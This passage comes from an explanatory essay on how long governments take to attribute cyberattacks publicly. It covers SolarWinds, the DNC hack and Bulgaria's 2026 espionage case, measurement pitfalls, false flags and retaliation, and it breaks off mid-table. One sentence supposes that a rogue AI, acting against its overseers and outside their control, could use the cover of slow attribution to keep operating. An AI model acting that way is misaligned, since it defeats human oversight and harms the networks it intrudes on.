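# How long it takes to attribute a cyberattack publicly, and what the delay does to retaliation

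## What public attribution is and which delay is meant

Public attribution of a cyberattack is an open statement that a particular actor is responsible for it. The statement that matters most usually comes from a government, though security companies, journalists and the attackers themselves also name culprits. Governments rarely name one straight away. Weeks, months or years can pass between the break-in and the accusation, and sometimes none comes. "Cyberattack" here has its everyday meaning of any malicious intrusion, as in Eichensehr (2020), without implying that the act is an "attack" under the law on the use of force. An intrusion is any unauthorised entry into a computer system, whether to spy, steal or break things.

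An official might learn one morning that someone has been inside the control systems of her country's largest power company. Engineers believe they have shut the intruder out. Her minister wants to know who did it and how the government will respond. She has a list of the usual suspects and the addresses of some servers in countries that probably weren't involved. She has to decide what to do without knowing who did it, and judge whether not knowing makes her situation safer or more dangerous.

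The best-known statement of the attribution problem comes from William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense. "Whereas a missile comes with a return address, a computer virus generally does not," Lynn (2010) wrote in *Defending a New Domain*, an article on the Pentagon's cyber strategy. He thought the forensic work might take months, if it succeeded at all. Discussing the article at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs LIVE* event, he widened the range to "weeks, months or even years". He worried about deterrence, because a state that doesn't know who attacked it can't retaliate, and so can't deter attackers by threatening to.

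Some of this is out of date. According to *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, the most advanced states no longer find it hard to identify the machines behind an intrusion. Egloff argues in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that much of the significant activity is now attributed, although the process is still tedious. Lynn was also talking about finding out who did it, which is a different event from announcing it.

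### The dates that matter

A full account of an intrusion has six dates in it:

1. First entry, when the intruder gets in.
2. Discovery, when somebody on the defending side notices. The time between entry and discovery is the dwell time.
3. Disclosure, when the public learns that an intrusion has happened, with or without a culprit.
4. Internal attribution, when the government reaches a conclusion for its own use.
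5. Public attribution, when it states that conclusion openly.
6. Response, when it imposes some cost on the supposed culprit.

In real cases, discovery often has two stages, because the first sign of trouble may look like an ordinary fault. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* points out that a computer can misbehave because of a bug or because an operator gave it the wrong input. People normally ask who did it only once somebody has decided that there was foul play. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, exploited this ambiguity. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic saboteurs for more than a year, and that European researchers eventually found the code. The Cato Institute doubts that the Iranians understood the breakdowns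 before they read about the sabotage in the *New York Times*. If that is right, the sabotage was disclosed publicly before its victim discovered it.

The opposite mistake happens too. In 2018 the US Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database. The supposed hackers were testers hired by the party's Michigan branch, as Baliga and colleagues recount.

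A government does not have to attribute a cyberattack publicly before it responds. If it is sure who carried out the attack, it can act in secret and never accuse anyone.

An attribution delay means little unless its starting date is given. Suppose that an intruder enters on 1 January, the victim notices on 1 September, the government settles on a culprit on 1 October, newspapers report the intrusion on 1 November, and the government names the culprit on 1 March of the next year. The delay is fourteen months from first entry, six from discovery and four from disclosure. The people who had to decide what to do lacked a culprit for only one month, between the discovery and the government's conclusion.

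That last figure is the one relevant to the official's behaviour, but public data hardly ever contain it. The public delay is longer because it may include the dwell time, before anyone had detected the attack, and it includes any time the government withholds its conclusion, for instance to protect its sources. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, note that senior officials see only a small fraction of the attribution process and the public sees even less. Officials also become confident gradually. They may have a decent suspicion in the first week and firm it up over the next twenty, and they can act at any point along the way.

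The delay in publicly attributing the Russian operation against the DNC before the 2016 US election depends heavily on the starting date. Russian intelligence got into the DNC's networks in July 2015 and stayed until at least June 2016, according to ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017), a declassified assessment from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. That office and the Department of Homeland Security publicly blamed the Russian government on 7 October 2016. The delay is about fifteen months if counted from the first entry, but about four months if counted from June 2016, when stolen e-mails from the wider operation began to appear on a website.

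### Who names the culprit, and how

EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which draws on a European database of cyber incidents, sorts attributions into several forms that differ in how quickly they come and how much weight they carry.

Technical reports, written mostly by security companies, use an attacker's tools and working habits to infer who it is. An unofficial statement is a leak, or a senior civil servant talking to a reporter. An official statement is a speech or press release in the government's own name. A legal attribution, typically an indictment, sets out evidence with a view to prosecution. Attackers also claim attacks themselves, which is common among activists and among criminals who want to frighten a victim into paying. EuRepoC finds that leaks and attackers' claims tend to come sooner after the start of an incident than official statements and legal action.

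The quicker forms of attribution, such as leaks and attackers' own claims, are easier to get wrong. Digital Guardian's *Premature Attribution* reproduces a statement from Burlington Electric, a Vermont utility, issued after a leak about a supposed hack of the company. The utility complained that an official had given one outlet inaccurate information and that wrong reports had then spread across the country. Attackers' claims deserve even less trust. "Guccifer 2.0", who took credit for the DNC hack, claimed to be an independent Romanian hacker, but ODNI judged with high confidence that the persona belonged to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

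Official statements carry a government's authority but often include little of its evidence. The October 2016 statement on Russia included none, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*. Indictments include more evidence. Keitner, in *Attribution by Indictment*, counts more than a dozen US indictments since 2014 that implicate China, Iran, Russia or North Korea in malicious cyber activity, ten of them from 2018. An indictment is also a response, because it puts named people at risk of arrest, so public attribution and response can happen on the same day.

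A government that publicly attributes a cyberattack might name a set of machines, a hacking group, some individuals or a state. In *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, Paulus (2023), writing with Christina Rupp, compared 164 official attributions of operations to other states by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan. Some identified individuals working for a particular state body, and others named only a hacking group. A reader who dates the accusation from the first mention of the group may get a much shorter delay than one who dates it from when a government names the state.

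ODNI describes attribution as a series of judgements about whether the incident was isolated, who probably did it, why, and whether a foreign government ordered or led it. These judgements can come at different times. In the DNC case, the October statement covered who was responsible and the broad aim of interfering in the election, while the public assessment that Moscow had wanted to help Donald Trump win came in January.

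### How sure, and how an attacker can mislead

An intelligence judgement often has two measures that are easy to confuse. Likelihood is how probable it is that something happened, while the confidence level (low, moderate or high) refers, in ODNI's account, to the evidence, reasoning and precedents behind the judgement. An analyst relying on one informant's unverifiable word could reasonably judge it likely that a certain country was behind an intrusion, but with low confidence. The US directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, bars analysts from stating likelihood and confidence level in the same sentence, as Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* explains.

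Agencies looking at the same case can also differ in how confident they are. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Trump, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had moderate confidence.

The security company Sophos reserves "high confidence" for judgements with several consistent sources, few gaps and little sign of deception, and warns in its *Confidence Assessment* that even these may be wrong. SC Magazine's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks* quotes Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, as saying that when the White House accuses somebody from the podium, the confidence is "100 percent". Joyce's agency supplies evidence for such accusations, so he is not a neutral judge of them, but he is probably right that governments speak up mainly when they feel sure. If so, the public record is a filtered sample and can't show how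 often a government's private first guess is wrong. The statements themselves don't settle the matter either, because only a few of those that Paulus examined gave any level of confidence or likelihood.

An attacker can influence that confidence with a false flag, which is evidence planted to put the blame on someone else. Investigators look at the language settings of the computer used to write the malware and at slang in its file names, but Rid and Buchanan warn that a sophisticated operation can fake both fairly easily. According to American authorities, the GRU used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools in the Middle East.

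Baliga and colleagues use both cases to illustrate how the more active one attacker is, the more readily a victim suspects it and the more safely everyone else can strike. The Olympic case is hard to reconcile with the claim by Kevin Mandia, head of the security company Mandiant, that avoiding false flags is "one of the last rules of the playground" for modern states.

A false flag can work even when it fools no intelligence service. The Cipher Brief suggests that it is often meant to weaken public confidence in the attribution, and with it the political will to respond. This is close to deniability, where the attacker can still deny an attack that others are fairly sure it carried out. In September 2016, for example, Putin denied any "state-level" Russian part in the DNC leaks.

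### What retaliation can consist of

Retaliation is any cost that a government imposes on the supposed culprit in response. From mildest to most severe, the main forms are roughly these:

- a formal protest or public accusation, which costs the culprit some reputation
- criminal charges against individuals
- expulsion of diplomats
- economic sanctions
- a cyber operation against the culprit's own systems
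- conventional military force
- nuclear weapons

The order of responses by severity is loose in the middle, since broad sanctions can hurt a country far more than a small cyber operation. States have threatened or used the most severe responses. Baliga and colleagues cite a 2018 US declaration that a cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and Israel's 2019 bombing of a building that allegedly housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first time a state had met a cyber threat with direct military force. Escalation means a response more severe than the act that prompted it, or a series of such responses.

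How long the official has to wait depends partly on how far down this list she means to go. A Tallinn Paper on the law of cyber operations, which ComplexDiscovery summarises, proposes that the required proof should rise with the severity of the response. A countermeasure (an otherwise unlawful act that the law permits because it answers another state's unlawful act) would require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the accusation is more likely true than false. Self-defence would require clear and convincing evidence. Governments needn't follow this one author's proposal, but under it an investigation could have enough evidence for a countermeasure and still be well short of enough for self-defence.

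The list also applies only if the culprit has assets to strike. Lynn pointed out that a terrorist group may have none, even after investigators have identified it.

### Two claims about the delay

One claim is that a delay in naming a culprit restrains retaliation, because anger cools and investigators have time to drop a wrong suspicion before anyone acts on it. The other is that the delay gives an unidentified actor a long period of cover in which to carry on. That actor could be a criminal gang, a state or a rogue AI (an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and outside their control).

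Evidence that delay restrains retaliation would include governments responding more mildly to slow attributions than to quick ones after intrusions of similar severity, or people in experiments wanting less retaliation when they learn the culprit's name later. Cases in which a government had the wrong suspect, waited, and found its mistake in time would also count. Evidence against it would include responses that follow the damage whatever the timing, public anger that grows during the wait, and leaders who don't wait at all. Leaders have acted without waiting outside computing. Rid and Buchanan list the 2014 abduction of three Israeli teenagers, which triggered that year's Gaza war, among events where leaders had to make grave decisions while the perpetrators' identity was still in dispute.

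Simply comparing quick and slow cases can mislead, though. Rid and Buchanan note that damage largely determines how many investigators a case gets, so minor intrusions may be slow to attribute and unlikely to provoke retaliation. Slow attribution would then coincide with mild responses even if the delay had no effect. And if a government identified the culprit within a week but waited a year to announce it, a mild response would not show that not knowing the culprit restrains retaliation.

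A test of whether delay hides an attacker should separate the attacker's presence in a network from its identity. If engineers find and evict an intruder after ten days and a government names it after four hundred, its presence in that network was hidden for only ten days. The public did not learn its name until much later, but the government may have known it for most of the time in between. The claim that delay hides attackers is stronger where actors kept operating while the authorities did not know who they were or were pursuing someone else. It is weaker where officials privately identified the intruder early, or where defenders blocked it without needing to know its name.

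Both claims can be true of the same case. If the official can't name anyone for six months, the delay may keep her from retaliating against the wrong country, but it may also give the intruder time to break into another power company. How much the intruder gains depends on what it still wants. A spy who has already taken the files gains little from staying anonymous longer, beyond escaping punishment, while an intruder with access to other networks can use the whole delay to exploit them.

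## Measuring the delay

Testing either claim requires a figure for the delay, which depends on the start date, the end date and the cases included. One analyst may measure to a security company's report and another to an indictment. One may also leave every intrusion that still has no named culprit out of the average. Settling these choices before looking at any cases helps analysts avoid choosing the method that gives the more striking number.

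### Starting and stopping the clock

The start date should depend on the question. To learn whether delay weakens officials' urge to retaliate, an analyst should measure from discovery, because officials can't be angry about an intrusion they haven't noticed. If the question is about the public's anger, the analyst should measure from disclosure. To learn how long an intruder avoided public blame, the analyst should measure from first entry, but report the time before and after discovery separately.

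The date of first entry is usually the least certain of these dates. Investigators reconstruct it from old logs, which may not go back far enough, and they revise it when they find earlier traces. Sometimes they publish only a year. If an intrusion began "in 2021" and a government named the culprit in June 2023, the delay is between 17 and 30 months, and recording that range is better than guessing a month.

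Any measure of the delay needs a rule for when it ends, covering who must speak, what they must name and how sure they must sound. The choice of speaker matters a lot. In *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations*, Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found that private bodies alone (security companies, corporate victims, news outlets) made 65% of the public attributions of state-sponsored operations from 2015 to early 2020, governments alone 25%, and both together 10%. If the delay ends at the first attribution by anyone, it will therefore mostly reflect how fast security companies publish. They can be quick because they don't have to worry about classified sources or a diplomatic row.

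Official acts can be ambiguous too. The European Union first used its cyber sanctions in July 2020, and Derian-Toth and colleagues point out that it was careful not to present them as attribution to a state. SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, looked at five attacks that led to such sanctions and found that "months, if not years" passed between incident and sanctions. But 27 governments had to agree on the sanctions, and one of them might have publicly named the culprit long before.

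Many intrusions are followed by several statements that would satisfy the rule. The simplest solution is to measure the delay to the earliest one, so that each intrusion has one delay, and to record the later statements in a separate column.

### SolarWinds on several clocks

The SolarWinds intrusion shows how much these choices matter. SolarWinds makes Orion, software that manages other organisations' networks. According to the company's investigation, intruders got into its systems in September 2019. They hid a back door in Orion updates, which customers, including US government departments, began installing in March 2020. The public learned of this on 13 December 2020. On 5 January 2021 four US agencies jointly said the intruder was "likely Russian in origin". On 15 April the White House formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

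| Clock starts at | "Likely Russian" statement, 5 January 2021 | Formal attribution, 15 April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First access to SolarWinds, September 2019 | about 16 months | about 19 months |
| First tainted updates, March 2020 | about 9 months | about 13 months |
| Disclosure, 13 December 2020 | 23 days | 123 days |

All six figures are correct, so a writer can choose nineteen months to argue that attribution is hopelessly slow, or just over three weeks to argue the opposite. But about fifteen of the nineteen months passed before the public, or apparently the US government, knew there was anything to attribute, so most of the longer delay was the time it took to notice the attack.

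The middle row is needed because, in an attack through a supplier, the intruders enter the supplier's network and its customers' networks at different times. They were inside SolarWinds for about six months before they could reach any customer through its software updates. For a government department that installed an infected update, the relevant start date is the day the back door arrived on its own network.

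The delay is even shorter if an analyst counts a cabinet member's remark as attribution. On 18 December 2020, five days after disclosure, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in a radio interview that the Russians were pretty clearly responsible. But the next day President Trump suggested that it might have been China. It seems better to require a statement made in the government's name, which rules out both remarks and moves the end date to 5 January.

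The delay from disclosure is 23 days if the rule accepts the 5 January statement, which was hedged with "likely", and 123 days if it requires an unqualified statement. The US government clearly had a suspect during the hundred days in between, so that period is weak evidence of how a government behaves when it doesn't know whom to blame.

The estimated start of the intrusion also moved earlier. In May 2021, a month after the formal attribution, SolarWinds' chief executive said that the intruders had been scouting the company's systems as early as January 2019. Counting from then would add about eight months to the longest figure in the table, even though naming the culprit took no longer.

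### What the datasets show

The most useful public source on how long attribution usually takes is EuRepoC, the European database of cyber incidents behind the Attribution Tracker. In its data, most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident. Official statements and legal action tend to come later, and some attributions take 50 months or more. The average delay has been falling.

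The four-month figure covers security companies' reports, leaks, and attackers' own claims of responsibility as well as government attributions. EuRepoC also counts each attribution separately, even when several concern the same incident. Suppose a ransomware gang claims an attack on the third day, two companies publish reports in the second month, and prosecutors bring an indictment in the fourth year. That attack adds four delays to the data, three of them under four months. Governments may therefore usually take much longer than four months, even though most attributions come within that time.

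Companies have a lot of influence on attribution totals. The largest share in the EU comes from Slovakia, because one large security company there publishes regularly. Criminals and "patriotic" hackers of Russian origin often claim responsibility for their own attacks. If such claims became more common, the average delay would fall even if investigators worked no faster.

EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that started between 2000 and 2024. It lists attributions in a separate file, so an analyst can make a stricter count by keeping only official statements and legal action. A single incident may take up several rows in that file, so the analyst has to group the rows by incident before calculating anything, or heavily discussed cases will count many times.

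The stricter count would be much smaller. Rupp and Paulus report that in August 2023 the repository listed 259 incidents that the victim's own government had attributed. The 3,416 figure is from a different date, so the ratio between the two is only a rough guide, but victims' governments evidently attribute a small minority of the recorded incidents.

*Strategic Publicity* (Lee, 2021), a Stanford thesis, uses a narrower dataset, covering only the US government's public attributions to other states from 2010 to 2020 and their timing. Lee found no single process behind these attributions, which came through four channels: technical alerts, criminal charges, official policy statements and unofficial ones.

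Lee then tested whether the timing depended on US relations with the accused state, US domestic politics, or whether a private company had already named the culprit, and found no systematic effect from any of them. The last result is the most surprising, since a company's public report would seem to put pressure on the government to name the culprit too. Two case studies, of an Iranian campaign and a Russian one, suggested that the timing depended instead on how the attributing agencies were organised.

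CISAC's *Strategic Publicity* (2021), the notice for a seminar at which Lee presented the work, says that the timing of public attribution "appears to vary significantly". *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes US attributions as inconsistent in timing, speaker and channel. An average delay for US attributions would combine alerts meant for immediate use by network defenders with indictments that prosecutors may have spent years preparing.

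It wouldn't be accurate to read Lee's result as proof that politics has no influence.

The dataset contains only intrusions that Washington eventually attributed. If bad relations with Iran made officials more likely to name Iran but didn't make them do it sooner, a comparison of timing would miss the effect. The number of cases is also modest. Rupp and Paulus's collection, which covers much the same practice, has 109 American attributions, and dividing those among four channels and several adversaries leaves few cases of each kind.

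### How long intruders go unnoticed

Any delay counted from first entry includes the dwell time. *M-Trends 2025* puts the global median dwell time at 11 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024, compared with 416 days for 2011.

Better detection probably explains some of that fall, but so does ransomware, because extortionists have to tell victims about the intrusion to get paid. In the 2024 cases where the attacker told the victim, the median was 5 days, compared with 10 when victims found the intruder themselves and 26 when an outsider, such as the police or a security company, told them. Spies have no reason to tell their victims, so the overall median is a poor guide to how long they can stay hidden. It also leaves out intruders nobody has found yet.

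To measure the time from discovery to attribution, an analyst needs both dates for each case. Subtracting Mandiant's 11 days from EuRepoC's four months doesn't give that time, because the two figures describe different sets of intrusions. Even within one set, the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the case-by-case differences.

### Intrusions with no named culprit

On 18 November 2026, Bulgaria announced that it had uncovered a five-year hacking operation against government databases (The Straits Times, *Bulgaria uncovers five-year cyberespionage operation*, 2026). The innovation minister, Ivan Vasilev, said the intruders had taken at least 130 gigabytes of documents, or more than 62 million pages. According to BNT's *Minister of Innovation*, investigators had found many international hacking groups in the state's systems, with activity going back to 2021.

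Vasilev did not name a country. The newspaper Standart also reports that investigators had not established whether the groups acted independently, together or on behalf of foreign states.

Standart says the government found the intrusion in August 2026, the month it first told the public. But the same article quotes the national cybersecurity coordinator, Velizar Varbanov, as saying that the first alert came on 23 June, when his centre heard of an anomaly on one institution's network. Only later analysis showed that the intruders had compromised many institutions. At the time of the November announcement, Bulgaria had still not named a state 148 days after the first alert, about three months after disclosure, and 58 to 71 months after first entry, depending on when in 2021 the operation began. These figures are minimums because the state remained unnamed.

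The day after the announcement, Bozhidar Bozhanov, a former minister for e-government, said that China was the most likely culprit and Russia the next most likely, 24 Chasa reported. He cited circumstantial signs and information of his own. His remarks shouldn't end the count, because he wasn't speaking for the government and he named two suspects. A looser stopping rule would have ended it that day.

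Researchers usually leave out cases that have not been publicly attributed, because there is no delay to record. This makes attribution look faster than it is. Some of the omitted cases are very old. *Attributing Digital Covert Action*, published in January 2024, re-examines WikiSaudiLeaks, a 2015 hack-and-leak operation that was still unattributed after more than eight years.

A better method is to keep open cases in the data and record how long each has lasted so far. Suppose an analyst has ten intrusions. Governments named a culprit in six of them, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 40 months after disclosure. The other four are still open 4, 10, 24 and 60 months after disclosure. Among the six completed cases, the median delay is 4 months and the mean is just under 10.

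To include the open cases, the analyst can use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It estimates the fraction of intrusions that remain unattributed after *t* months:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every attribution month tᵢ up to t

Here nᵢ is the number of intrusions still under observation and unattributed just before month tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number attributed in that month. In the example, three of the ten intrusions are attributed by month 3, so 70% remain unattributed. The case that has been open for four months then leaves the calculation because its later outcome is unknown, leaving six. One of the six is attributed in month 5, which lowers the estimated fraction still unattributed to 58% (70% × 5/6). One of the remaining five is attributed in month 8, which lowers it to 47% (58% × 4/5). The fraction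 first drops below half at month 8, so the estimated median is 8 months, twice the estimate from the completed cases alone.

The mean is harder to estimate. If governments named culprits in all four open cases today, the mean for the ten would be 15.7 months, so the final figure can't be lower than that. If any of the four is never attributed, there is no meaningful mean.

The method assumes that the open cases have the same prospects as other cases of the same age, which may be false here. As Derian-Toth and colleagues explain, a government may keep its conclusion to itself, raise the matter privately with the suspected state, or decide that an investigation isn't worth the resources. Bozhanov doubted that Bulgaria's government would dare to name either of his suspects. If he is right, more evidence won't close the case, and treating it as merely unfinished makes the estimate too optimistic.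 The analyst should therefore also report the plain share of intrusions attributed within a fixed period, such as a year, and the number that remained open.

### Why averages fall, and why they jump

Intrusions that have not yet been attributed also distort trends. Suppose half of all intrusions always take 2 months to attribute and the other half take 30. By the end of 2026, every intrusion that began in 2023 has been attributed, with an average delay of 16 months. Of those that began in 2026, only the quick half can have been attributed, so the average is 2 months. A chart of average delay by starting year would show a large improvement even though attribution had not become any faster.

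This is a reason to be cautious about EuRepoC's falling average. The fall may be real, since investigators have better tools and more practice than ten years ago. But EuRepoC warns that old operations that haven't yet been attributed can affect the averages. Grouping cases by the year of attribution doesn't fully solve the problem. If the number of intrusions keeps growing, quick attributions of recent intrusions will outnumber slow attributions of older ones, and the average will fall even if attribution isn't getting faster.

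A fairer comparison allows the same amount of time for attribution in every year. The analyst includes only intrusions that are at least twelve months old and calculates the share from each year that had a named culprit within twelve months. In the imaginary example, that share is 50% every year, which is correct.

Old espionage cases raise the average delay. If nine intrusions each took 3 months to attribute and one spying operation took 60, the median is 3 months but the mean is 8.7, which is not close to any of the ten delays. Reporting only the mean misrepresents the usual case, while reporting only the median hides the spying operation, which may be the most serious of the ten. Both are worth reporting, along with the longest delay and the range that contains the middle half of the cases.

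Better detection can increase the average measured delay. Bulgaria found its intruders after it installed a national system that, according to BNT, gave the first unified picture of government networks. Varbanov said the system had revealed incidents that had gone unnoticed for years. If Bulgaria ever names a culprit, the case will enter the averages with a delay of about five years or more, whereas without the new system it might never have been counted.

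New legal powers have a similar effect. The EU had no cyber sanctions regime until 2019, about four years after the 2015 attack on the German parliament. Its delay in punishing those hackers is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it could act now.

How a list selects its cases matters for the same reason. The Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2026), which briefs the US Congress, lists selected attacks that were discovered or ended within the past decade, even if they began earlier. EuRepoC's global dataset selects cases by start date. An operation that ran from 1998 to 2017 could appear in the CRS list but not in EuRepoC's, so lists like the CRS one will tend to include more long operations that went undetected for years.

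## Where the time goes between discovery and accusation

After an intrusion is discovered, investigators have to find out who did it, and then a government has to decide whether and when to name the culprit publicly. Outsiders see only the total delay, so they may wrongly assume that difficult forensics explains all of it.

One case needed hardly any forensics. On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers in a hotel car park in The Hague. Their rented car held equipment for breaking into the Wi-Fi of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) next door, and the call logs on their phones linked them to GRU headquarters. The Dutch put them on a plane to Russia the next day. The government publicly accused Russia on 4 October, 174 days after the arrests. SWP's *Attribution* (2021), the study of EU sanctions cases, counts this as a prompt announcement.

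Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers. Technical investigators ask how the intruder got in, operational analysts ask what sort of operation it was and who could have mounted it, and senior officials ask who was responsible and why. Computer evidence helps less with each successive question. Most cases involve roughly the same steps, but the order varies because investigators return to the logs when they form a new hypothesis, and an intelligence service sometimes hears of an operation before any engineer notices it.

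### Finding out who did it

Investigators first have to preserve the evidence, while the engineers at the official's power company want clean machines running again. Wiping an infected machine also erases its memory, where investigators can sometimes find the commands an intruder gave. Some intruders also alter the timestamps in log files. Investigators may detect these changes by comparing the logs with records the intruder couldn't reach, such as those of an internet provider.

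Victims can slow this step for non-technical reasons. In Cloud Hopper, a Chinese espionage operation that reached companies through their IT suppliers, SWP reports that some suppliers withheld information about their clients because they feared liability. After the Bundestag, the German parliament, was hacked in 2015, its IT staff needed help from two executive agencies. One was the domestic intelligence service, which had once surveilled members of the Left Party, whose computers were among those affected. Copying the evidence before cleaning the machines, and agreeing beforehand who may see it, would save time in cases like these.

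Next, investigators reconstruct the intrusion. They look for "indicators of compromise", such as internet addresses, digital fingerprints of known malicious programs, or patterns of behaviour. From these they work out how the intruders got in, where they went and what they were after. The entry point can be an ordinary e-mail. The 2011 breach of the security company RSA began when an employee retrieved a message titled "2011 Recruitment Plan" from the junk folder and opened the attachment.

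Reconstruction takes much longer when one intrusion is a step toward another. Intruders reportedly used what they took from RSA to get into Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, so nobody could fully explain the second breach without evidence from the first. Old versions of the malware also add work. Researchers discovered the main Stuxnet program in July 2010 and later found traces of it from November 2005.

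Investigators usually discover that they have misread an attack when some behaviour doesn't fit their explanation. NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, looked at first like a variant of Petya, a known criminal ransomware program. But the attackers had given victims a single e-mail address for recovering their data, which the provider promptly blocked, and analysts later found that the program destroyed data permanently. Both choices were unusual for extortionists who wanted to be paid.

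Comparing an attack with the work of known groups can be the quickest step. Attackers reuse code and servers to save money, and they work regular hours. Rid and Buchanan recount that the five Chinese officers whom the United States indicted in 2014 had set their malware to stop contacting their servers at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. In the Bundestag case, an independent researcher, Claudio Guarnieri, suggested within about two months that APT 28 was responsible, a hacking group that a security company had described the year before.

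Matching an intrusion to a known group is slow when the intruder uses common tools or entirely new ones. Analysts can also easily read too much into a match. The security company FireEye found suppliers that provided the same software to several hacking groups, so shared code may mean only a shared supplier. Rare code is better evidence. Researchers tied Duqu, a spying program, to Stuxnet's creators because the two programs shared modules that weren't widely available. Analysts also disagree about where one group ends and another begins, and Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) note in *Stateless Attribution* that companies give the same groups different names. Analysts should be able to spot an error when independent clues conflict, for example if the intruder's working hours fit one country and the servers' registration details another. They may miss it if all the clues are easy to fake.

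Secret intelligence can help identify an attacker when the forensic evidence is inconclusive. Rid and Buchanan use the term "aperture", borrowed from intelligence officers, for the range of sources that investigators can bring to a case. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a long theft of data from American military and research networks that came to light in 1998. The FBI was overwhelmed at first. In early 1999 a Pentagon unit joined the investigation, using intercepts, human sources and old overhead photographs of suspect buildings, which it checked for signs that communications equipment had recently been installed. These sources, more than the traces on the hacked machines, allowed the Americans to attribute the operation to the Russian government.

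Nobody can predict how long this will take if an agency needs a new source, but an agency that is already watching the attackers may know almost immediately. According to press reports that SWP cites, Dutch intelligence broke into the network of another Russian group, APT 29, in 2014 and watched its members through the security cameras in their building.

Davis and colleagues argue that many private investigations have reached high confidence without such help, but Rid and Buchanan think only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with much certainty. Both may be right, since careless attackers are common and leave plenty of evidence for companies to find. Secret sources can also be wrong. The best protection is to check whether a source's account matches forensic details that the source couldn't have learned from public reports.

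The investigators then have to link the operators to a government. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, did this for a hacker who called himself "cpyy". Registration records connected the name to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder marked "office", with pictures of military hats and buildings. Hartley used the pictures of buildings to identify the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Without slips like these, making the link may take years or depend on intercepts that a government can't publish.

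"Linked to a government" can also describe different degrees of involvement. Egloff, who wrote his framework for public attribution with Max Smeets, uses the scholar Jason Healey's ten-degree scale of state responsibility. A government that merely tolerates hackers can deny involvement more easily than one that employs them, and proving its part takes longer. Prejudice also does the most damage when investigators judge a government's role. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who correctly trace an attack to Saudi Shia activists and then assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders. A reviewer could catch the error by asking which evidence implicates Iran.

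Finally, the analysts set a confidence level. Davis and colleagues found no standard method for weighing evidence and no common scale of confidence across the cases they reviewed, so agencies that agree on the facts can still spend weeks arguing over the wording. In serious cases, a government may have a separate "red team" repeat the whole analysis, which takes time but is the most direct way to expose a weak assumption. A minister can shorten this step by accepting a lower level of confidence, which is reasonable when deciding which networks to defend first but much less so when choosing a country to punish.

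### Deciding to say so

Once a government has identified the attacker, officials have to decide what evidence to release. They tend to favor secrecy, because a detailed accusation reveals how investigators caught the attacker. In February 2014, the Russian security company Kaspersky published a report on a spying operation called Careto, and the operators dismantled it within an hour. Any agency that had been secretly monitoring Careto would have lost that source of intelligence.

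Egloff and Smeets point out that the watcher may belong to an ally. Canadian intelligence and Kaspersky, for instance, were both tracking the same French espionage operation. They add that an agency may learn a lot from watching an exposed group rush to clean up, but it has to prepare for that before the announcement, which takes time.

Governments publish their findings sooner when the evidence is already public or the source is already lost. After the arrests in The Hague, for example, the Russians knew how the Dutch had caught them. A government that has identified the right country can still make the mistake of publishing so little evidence that few people believe it. Publishing more lets outside experts check the analysis, and they may find errors that the agencies missed.

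Governments consult allies next, or at the same time. According to Paulus and Rupp, states can coordinate by making a joint accusation, supporting another state's accusation as it comes out, or endorsing it afterwards. Joint accusations probably take longest, because each government has to be satisfied with the evidence and agree on a text and a date. The Dutch announcement coincided with British condemnation and with American charges against seven Russian officers, and the United States had asked the Netherlands for legal assistance only that August. Some of the 174 days presumably went on this coordination. Agreement among allies is a weaker check than it looks if they all rely on the same agency's evidence. Their responses are more informative when one of them holds separate evidence or declines to sign.

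The government also has to choose when to make the announcement, which depends on what it wants to achieve. Egloff and Smeets list possible goals, including setting rules for state behaviour, deterring the attacker, disrupting its work, helping others defend themselves, building solidarity with allies and earning credibility for the agencies. In their framework, they also consider whether four factors help or hinder public attribution: the intelligence, the severity of the incident, the geopolitical context and what the government can do afterwards.

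These goals call for different speeds. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said the agency had publicly tied the exploitation of one software flaw to the GRU because network administrators patch a flaw faster when they know a state is exploiting it. Such an announcement is most useful early. A government that wants to establish a rule can wait for a better example. Ordinary espionage is a poor one because most states practise it and international law largely doesn't forbid it. Sometimes a government never makes the accusation. When Davis and colleagues wrote in 2017, the US government had still not publicly accused China of stealing millions of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, though China's responsibility was widely assumed.

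The dates that SWP collects show roughly how much of the delay came before the attacker was identified and how much came after. WannaCry, in the second row, was a ransomware worm that hit about 150 countries. GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Five Eyes are the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

| Case | Start | Earliest known sign that a government had a culprit | Public accusation |
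|---|---|---|---|
| Bundestag hack | 30 April 2015 | 2016, remarks by the head of German domestic intelligence | autumn 2018, German government |
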